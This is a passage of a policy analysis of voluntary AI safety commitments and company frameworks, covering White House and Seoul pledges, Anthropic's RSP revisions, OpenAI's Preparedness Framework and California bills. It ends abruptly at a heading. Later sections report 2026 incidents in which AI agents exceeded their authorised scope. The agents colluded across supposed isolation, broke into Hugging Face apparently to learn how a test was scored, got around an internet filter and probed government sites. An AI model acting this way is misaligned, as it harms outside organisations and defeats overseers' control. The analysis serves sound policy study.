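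2. Share information about dangers with one another and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft, including theft by employees.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Help people to recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks.
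8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, both then in use. The companies also did not promise to hold back a model that did badly in its tests. They had to report risks but not eliminate them, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* pointed out.

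White House officials admitted that they could not enforce the commitments and that some companies were already doing some of what they had promised, according to Diamond's CNN report, *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Most of the seven companies already ran their own red-teaming, but the promise that all of them would let outsiders test their systems before release was new. Davis Wright Tremaine's legal note, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), raised the possibility that the commitments could be enforced indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that broke a public promise.

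Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. Several of the later signatories mainly build products on other companies' models. The September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (White House, 2023), acknowledged that companies' responsibilities differ with their roles.

### A bridge to law, or a blocker

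The talks began in May 2023, when President Biden met AI executives. In Congress, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had announced a blueprint for AI legislation, and two senators had proposed a bill to examine whether AI could help people develop biological weapons. The administration was also preparing an executive order.

Officials presented the commitments as temporary. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, called them "a bridge to where we need to go" and said that outside testing would help prepare for government oversight. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden said that managing the risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. But nobody set a date for those regulations, or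 for reviewing the commitments if no regulations came.

In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, the researchers Ee and O'Brien wrote that it remained to be seen whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". They had some grounds for hope, since Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the announcement. Ee and O'Brien also thought the White House's support might ease other researchers' concerns that antitrust law could limit cooperation on safety.

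They were more doubtful about what the companies had left open. The seven had not agreed on when a company may release a model's weights for anyone to download, or on how test results should affect launch decisions. The companies had promised to mark AI-generated sound and images but apparently not text. These gaps matter for framing because a legislature that copied the commitments would have required companies to test their models without saying what happens when a model fails.

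Within days of the commitments in July 2023, Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, written for the law firm's clients, suggested that they might steer future rules towards what the industry would support. They might also "perhaps forestall regulation", since Congress would feel less urgency if companies were following the guidelines voluntarily. The companies' own lawyers could surely see this too, which supports the claim that the companies knew of the benefit, but not that they signed because of it.

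### How researchers scored the companies

The most thorough check on the commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all sixteen signatories on what they had published by 31 December 2024.

The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. The promise to protect model weights, for instance, became three indicators, covering secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access them. They then searched each company's reports, policies and web pages, with some help from an AI search tool. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it met the indicator. Press reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count.

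Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, such as the companies' promise to "protect children" without saying how.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The scores also varied greatly between commitments:

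| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Many companies make no such models and got the points automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only two showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 belonged to a government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
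| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk named in the commitments |
| Helping with society's greatest problems | 35% | None showed that it helps citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outside reports of weaknesses | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven scored zero |

The last row has two values because Wang and colleagues score Palantir's protection of weights differently in their text (no points) and their chart (full marks). The commitment ranks last with either value.

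The companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, against 44.6% for the September signatories. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. Signing early does not seem to have mattered in itself. Six of the seven July signatories had joined the Frontier Model Forum by the time of the study, and they took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. The Forum publishes guidance that helps its members keep such commitments, but these six companies are also among the largest developers.

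### Do the scores reveal a motive?

A company that signed mainly to impress lawmakers would probably keep promises that are visible or help sales and neglect those that are expensive or hard to see. Some of the results fit this pattern. Every company described its models' abilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives, since customers want to know what they are buying. Few companies showed that they protect their model weights, which is expensive and invisible to customers. Only four of the original seven companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, earned a point for outside testing, even though officials had presented it as the new part of the commitments.

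Other results are harder to explain if companies were seeking publicity. Helping to cure cancer or teaching the public about AI makes excellent publicity, yet companies scored only 35% on that commitment. Half of them scored zero on offering rewards for reporting weaknesses, even though such rewards work only if outsiders know about them, which gives a company that wants credit good reason to advertise them.

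Secrecy could explain part of the low score on model weight security. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail may help attackers. Wang and colleagues accept this but reply that each of the three points was earned by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

The scoring method also exaggerates the gap between the best and worst commitments. Companies that make no audio or visual models got full scores for marking that content, and companies that largely do not develop models could score zero for not protecting weights. The eight companies that do make audio or visual models averaged 84% on marking content. The six Forum members, all of which develop large models, averaged 44% on protecting weights. Counting only these companies would narrow the gap from about 70 points or more to about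 40, which is still large.

Smaller companies such as Inflection may have scored badly because they had too few staff to test their models and document the tests. That is a poor explanation for Amazon and Microsoft, neither of which got the point for outside testing.

Public reporting offers the cleanest comparison, because companies had promised to publish both their models' abilities and their safety evaluations. All sixteen published the abilities, and five published the evaluations. Secrecy is a weaker excuse here because the promise was to publish, although the companies had reserved the right to withhold dangerous details. A missing evaluation did not always break the promise, because Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, while the July commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released. For the September group, the White House changed this to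 models more powerful than the company's own best.

High scores can be misleading too. A year after the first commitments, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies had technically met most of them, but often weakly. Microsoft's programme for rewarding outside reports, for example, excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft full marks for rewarding such reports. The company may have improved its programme in the months between the two assessments, but a yes-or-no indicator can also hide exclusions like this one.

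The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023. A company that already tested its models could earn points without doing anything new. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they have done to keep it. The scores are good evidence that companies did not always show they had kept the promises they signed, but weak evidence of why they signed them.

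### The Seoul commitments

Companies went further at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen of them, including Zhipu of China, Mistral of France, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* summarises the terms. Each company would publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

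Most developers had no safety framework before Seoul, but a signatory that still lacked one afterwards was on course to break a promise. More than half of the twelve frameworks appeared only in 2025. Ten of the twelve came from the original signatories, and the other two from Magic and Nvidia. Six signatories still had none in November 2025: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

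Publishing a framework did not always fulfil the promise. Bengio and colleagues found that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a model's abilities to the harm they could cause, so the level of risk a company would refuse to accept often remains implicit. METR also counted four frameworks without a promise to halt development. Even if two of the four belonged to Magic and Nvidia, at least two of the original signatories had left out something they agreed to in Seoul.

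In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all acted on a danger that frameworks describe. They strengthened the safeguards on new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The Seoul summit may have had little to do with this, since Anthropic had committed to such safeguards in 2023.

Britain had already had trouble with a voluntary promise before it co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea. Four developers had agreed at an earlier summit to let governments test their models before release, but by April 2024 three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry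 pointed to the voluntary Seoul agreements, which it said "speak for themselves".

### Why Congress passed no law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 placed some mandatory requirements on AI companies. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but the companies' promises remained. Congress has passed no statute to replace them, and in September 2026 the White House again turned to voluntary pledges. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable AI systems. This describes federal policy fairly but understates the role of California's SB 53.

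The companies made their commitments, but the law that was supposed to follow never came, and it might not have come even without them. Morrison Foerster's note described Congress in July 2023 as still gathering information and not close to passing a national AI law. Congress had also failed to regulate social media companies in their early years, and officials had that failure in mind when they negotiated the commitments.

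The lack of a law may even have led to the commitments. A president cannot pass a statute alone, but he can get promises from seven companies within months. Lyon and Maxwell describe the same situation in their work on government-backed voluntary programmes, where officials use a weak measure because opposition rules out a stronger one. The president elected in 2024 also cancelled existing binding rules, which the 2023 promises can hardly explain.

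Some people used the White House commitments to argue for a law. Harris (2024), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee, called them positive but insufficient and cited them as evidence that self-regulation would not work. He recalled that Facebook's owner had voluntarily reduced the number of viral videos on its platforms in 2018, and that TikTok then filled the gap.

The commitments could still have delayed legislation. A senator who heard that companies were already testing their models may have given a bill lower priority, a possibility Morrison Foerster had raised. To show that this happened, critics would need a bill that stalled while its opponents cited the commitments, or legislators who said they had decided to wait because of them. The content of the promises doesn't show whether the companies wanted to avoid a law. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm facing an unlikely law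 needs to offer only a little restraint to keep people from campaigning for it, and the companies promised several things that some of them already did. But companies with no thought of avoiding a law would also have had little reason to refuse such promises if the president asked for them.

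## What Anthropic and OpenAI did when their frameworks became costly

A promise to stop developing dangerous models is easy to keep while no model is dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both came close to the point where their promises would be hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February, before its most demanding safeguards fell due. OpenAI halted some of its training in August and again in September, and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. But by then OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and federal officials were investigating, so the framework may not be the reason for these decisions.

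### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched a set of dangerous abilities with required safeguards. The company classed its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help.

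Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying releases whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and at least every three months. If a test showed warning signs and the security for the next level wasn't ready, it would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the main ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

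The 2023 policy made almost no allowance for competitors' behavior. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state's reckless development threatening an imminent global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning would lead to a race to the bottom.

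When it announced the policy, Anthropic said it hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would have to solve safety problems before building more powerful models. It also offered the policy as inspiration to policymakers. Anthropic drew the British government's attention to its commitment to pause, which it later dropped. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement addressing British government policy, it called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its framework.

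### Revisions before 2026

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception for competitors. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, said the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including that from its own models, and make the case for regulation to the US government. The main text still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

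Other changes removed or relaxed obligations as they came due. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) records that one round of tests finished three days late. The company then extended the interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before it built a model at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft of model weights by employees with access to the systems that hold them. It activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that month.

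Anthropic's reason for narrowing the standard was that dangerous misuse would involve many people getting hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. That is plausible, but the timing suggests that the company also couldn't have met the broader standard. Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments before joining Anthropic, largely confirms this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He recalls that some people at the company thought the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time they had.

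A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, appeared just as news came out that Claude Opus 4 had become the first model to trigger ASL-3.

Even the narrower standard was burdensome. Anthropic expected roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security. Its filters for weapons requests sometimes blocked harmless requests, and staff had to handle complaints, judge customers' requests for exemptions and get partner companies to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy, but he is less sure the result was worth the effort.

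### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Slashdot's summary of a TIME article, Anthropic's chief executive and board approved it unanimously.

| Subject | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause whenever models outgrow the safeguards | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay only in certain situations, which depend on competitors |
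| Competitors | No allowance, except in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without them | Strongest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
| Later safety levels | Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Describe ASL-4 in a future update | No list of safeguards; developers should make a "strong argument" that their models are safe |
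| Reporting | Share test results where possible | Publish summaries of reports on abilities and safeguards | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and safety goals that are not binding |

Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving very capable models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can do the same.

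Neither promise applies when several companies are closely matched and one of them has weak safeguards. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, and the 2023 policy would still have required one.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. In April 2026 it added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it can pause whenever it sees fit. It also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults about the policy, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

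### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't keep the total risk low by itself. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also describes three difficulties with the old policy. The tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one would not have persuaded anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for later levels. The strongest of these safeguards would protect model weights against the most capable state attackers, and Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls that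 level of security "currently not possible".

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had argued for it for about a year. In his account, Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were still below the thresholds, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements.

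Some of these judgements had become close for Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The ability to do so was one of the old policy's thresholds, and Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0 removed that threshold. Crossing it would not have forced the long pause that Karnofsky feared. It required only security that Anthropic already had and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals, while the more demanding requirements came at the next threshold up.

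Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by Anthropic would have done any good, because some competitors would have treated it as an opportunity and the public, without clear evidence of danger, would have thought the company was raising a false alarm. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly said in an interview quoted by Futurism that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

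### The critics' reading

Critics can argue that Anthropic gained trust from a promise that required no sacrifice in 2023, used that trust to influence policymakers, and withdrew the promise when keeping it was about to require one. Karnofsky concedes part of this. He says a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies, but that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to one, and that the company is responsible for that impression. Commenting on a copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* posted to the forum LessWrong, one reader quoted an earlier text on if-then commitments that included a promise to delay development "if needed". The reader found it odd to suppose that this meant only if competitors delayed too.

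Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, are more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They had already thought a real pause unlikely. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its own models added little risk.

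They still fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They also point out that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals. The collective action argument doesn't easily answer this objection, because a safety budget would not have required Anthropic to stop while others continued.

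If one company can't solve the problem alone, as Anthropic argues, that is also a reason for stronger regulation. Williams and Freund think Anthropic hasn't lobbied for regulation as strongly as its argument implies it should.

In the economic model of self-regulation, a company needs little restraint to head off an unlikely law, and Anthropic cites an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for the change. But a company that sincerely wanted common rules would also revise its plans when those rules failed to arrive. The safeguards Anthropic kept are better evidence of its motives, because a company interested only in heading off a federal law could have cut back its expensive weapons filters too. However, customers, state law and the fear of lawsuits gave Anthropic other reasons to keep them.

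Dropping the pledge openly was also a strange choice for a company that only wanted to look safe. It could have left the promise in place, taken credit for it, and relied on the footnote when the time came. Karnofsky expected the change to upset people, and he thought regulators might conclude either that companies' safety talk meant little or that companies can't be left to manage the risk. The second conclusion would make a law more likely.

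Another possible explanation is California's SB 53, which now lets the state fine large developers that break their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation, but a company that expected to break a promise had a new reason to remove it first. SB 53 was probably not the main cause, though, because Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Karnofsky began arguing for the change well before the law took effect.

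### OpenAI's framework and its clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels. Under the April 2025 version, a model reached the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI had to have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model reached the Critical level if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then needed safeguards during development. The framework applied these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement.

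The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

That last condition sets a minimum, but a low one if the competitor has hardly any safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 footnote set no minimum, but it required the company to press for regulation if it ever lowered its safeguards. OpenAI's clause doesn't require this, so OpenAI could respond to a reckless competitor by relaxing its own rules without pressing for regulation.

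### The attack, the pauses and the withheld model

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that the main aim of the attack was to find out how the test was scored.

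OpenAI moved to contain the agents, as any company would have done even without a framework. Its April 2025 framework tied most safeguards to a model's release, and these agents were still in testing. The framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet said that any model might have reached that level. So it did not clearly require a halt in July, even though the agents had already harmed another company.

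On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

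The restrictions on Astra follow from the framework, because a possible Critical rating called for safeguards during development. It is less clear that the framework required the wider pause. Axios' report on that pause, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), suggests that OpenAI thought its existing rules fell short.

The August measures set back training on OpenAI's most valuable models by some weeks, but customers saw little delay. OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, but only a small group of testers got its full hacking abilities. The company was also under pressure by August, because the attack was public, outside investigators were preparing reports, and a federal trade inquiry had begun.

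The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

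This is the strongest case for saying the framework required a pause. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical, and an agent that gets past its restrictions during training is evidence that the safeguards on development are too weak. The pause could also set OpenAI back much more than the August one, because OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. But outside pressure had also grown. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack earlier that month, and an AI company whose agents probe government websites has good reason to show officials that it is in control.

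On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). If GPT-6.1 was at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, OpenAI's framework required safeguards that could restrain it, and the tests suggested that OpenAI didn't have them.

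Giving up a planned release hurts a company with close competitors. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 less than a week earlier. OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Reuters reported on 29 September, citing Bloomberg. OpenAI could have tried to use the rival clause by pointing to its competitors, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

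Commercial caution could still explain the decision. Businesses that give an agent access to their files and accounts need it to stay within its instructions. An agent that doesn't could damage customers' systems or break into someone else's. After July, OpenAI could hardly tell a court that it had not foreseen this. Investors would probably forgive a late model more easily than a second attack, and OpenAI still had Astra to sell.

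Astra's main danger was that people might use it for cyberattacks, and OpenAI released it with limits on those abilities. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, which might exceed its instructions no matter who used it. These decisions are consistent with protecting customers and avoiding lawsuits, but also with following its framework, since filters can block a user's dangerous request more easily than they can make an unreliable agent obey.

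### Anthropic paused too

Anthropic had similar incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

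Anthropic paused part of its training about six months after dropping its pledge to pause. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading AI company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of a policy like the Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2026 pauses don't clearly refute him, because they followed incidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies had made different promises but took similar steps in the same summer, which suggests that the incidents and the attention they attracted mattered more than the wording of either framework.

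The frameworks may still have helped. Staff who had spent years preparing for dangerous thresholds probably found it easier to recognise a problem and agree on what to stop. Karnofsky says the old policy had force inside Anthropic mostly because everyone knew that the company's leaders had publicly committed to a goal.

### How independent graders scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks before Anthropic's rewrite. They took their 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they looked for passages in the company's framework that met it and explained their score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

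A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%:

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The low scores have an innocent explanation, which Stelling and colleagues partly accept. AI risk management is young, and nobody knows how to measure some of the dangers, so a company could write vague commitments because it honestly didn't know what to promise. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks.

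Companies can less easily blame poor governance on ignorance, because other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Yet the median company scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored 0% for internal audit. Anthropic, with 75%, was the only one to describe a risk officer's role in detail. These arrangements need no scientific breakthrough, but they make it harder for managers to overrule safety staff. Their absence suggests that many companies wanted to keep the freedom to do so, whether to head off regulation or to run their business as they liked.

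Many frameworks also said that a company "may consider" important steps such as pausing, and several measured the company's risk against that of its competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let the whole industry lower its standards. Anthropic's rewrite moved further in this direction.

High scores are also weak evidence of motive. The study graded the texts, so a company that wanted only to impress legislators could earn points for promises it never expected to keep. Soon after the study, the highest-scoring company dropped its pledge to pause.

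### Weighing the two records

Anthropic's retreat is good evidence that its pledge to pause was easy to make and withdraw. The company dropped the pledge as it approached the thresholds where compliance would be expensive, and its board could do so without anyone else's consent. Lawmakers would have been mistaken to rely on the pledge in place of a law. But the retreat is weaker evidence that Anthropic made the pledge to influence lawmakers. A company that sincerely underestimated the expense in 2023 would have faced the same choice in 2026, and Anthropic had meanwhile paid for safeguards that it kept after dropping the pledge.

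OpenAI visibly gave up more than Anthropic did, and a company that treated its framework purely as publicity would have been more likely to release GPT-6.1 and rely on its rival clause. But each of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident that had brought, or was likely to bring, investigators, lawsuits or worried customers. No case from 2026 shows either company giving up a profitable model because of its framework alone, before anything had gone wrong and without outside scrutiny.

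## When frameworks became law in the United States and the European Union

A company that sincerely wants every developer to take precautions should welcome a law requiring them, since it already pays for them and its competitors may not, but a company that made its promises only to avoid a law should resist even one that copies them. In 2024 OpenAI and California's main business groups cited voluntary commitments as a reason to reject SB 1047, a state bill that required much more than companies had promised. In 2025 SB 53 required little more than they had promised. Anthropic supported it, but the business groups still opposed it or held out for changes.

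### What SB 1047 would have added

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and would have required their developers to write a "safety and security protocol" before training. In a letter to the legislature that July, Anthropic (2024) called these protocols broadly similar in spirit to its own framework and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic.

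The bill also included duties that companies had not taken on voluntarily, or that the state would now enforce. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and CSIS describe the main ones:

- Release ban: a developer could not use or release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.
- Audits: outside auditors would check whether developers complied.
- Shutdown: developers had to be able to turn off a model completely.
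- Incident reports: developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.
- Customer checks: companies that rent out large computing clusters had to find out who was using them and why.
- A new state board would oversee the developers.

The release ban in SB 1047 was close to what companies had already promised at Seoul in May 2024, which was not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below their own thresholds. The bill, however, would have let the state go to court over whether the risk was unreasonable.

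According to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, Wiener argued that promises were not enough because "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years" or what profit pressures they will face. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of breaking its internal safety rules, also supported the bill. He didn't think the company should be trusted to follow its own procedures when a lot of money was at stake.

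### Voluntary commitments as an argument against the bill

SB 1047 comes close to the evidence that critics of the White House commitments need, a bill that failed while its opponents cited them.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. He listed federal efforts already under way, including bills in Congress, President Biden's executive order and the voluntary commitments, and said these had "reinforced our existing practices" (OpenAI, 2024). He described the commitments as part of the executive order, although companies had made them three months before the order.

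Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing safety protocols but not to the protocols themselves or the release ban. Kwon's argument therefore depended on federal action being likely. Wiener had no confidence in that, and pointed out that the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. President Trump rescinded the order five months after Kwon wrote.

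Business groups used the commitments more directly. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a leaflet telling legislators to vote no, argued for a national approach and said this was why many of the groups' members had signed the White House commitments. After the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and thirteen other groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They again cited their members' support for the commitments, and added that they would "even support doing something similar in California" through an executive order or a bill the following year.

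Meta and Google made different arguments. Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, LAist reported. Rob Sherman, a Meta privacy executive, wrote to Wiener in June that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests the bill required, and that industry and governments were working together to choose some. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* called this the first time Meta had publicly attacked state AI regulation. A month before the letter, Meta had promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. A company can set such thresholds before anyone agrees on how to measure them, but then it alone judges whether a model has crossed them.

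Some of the opposition rested on mistakes. Critics claimed that developers would have to guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that the bill then required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full certainty. By September the standard was "reasonable care", but the Chamber still complained in its letter of "unrealistic guarantees".

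### Anthropic's two letters

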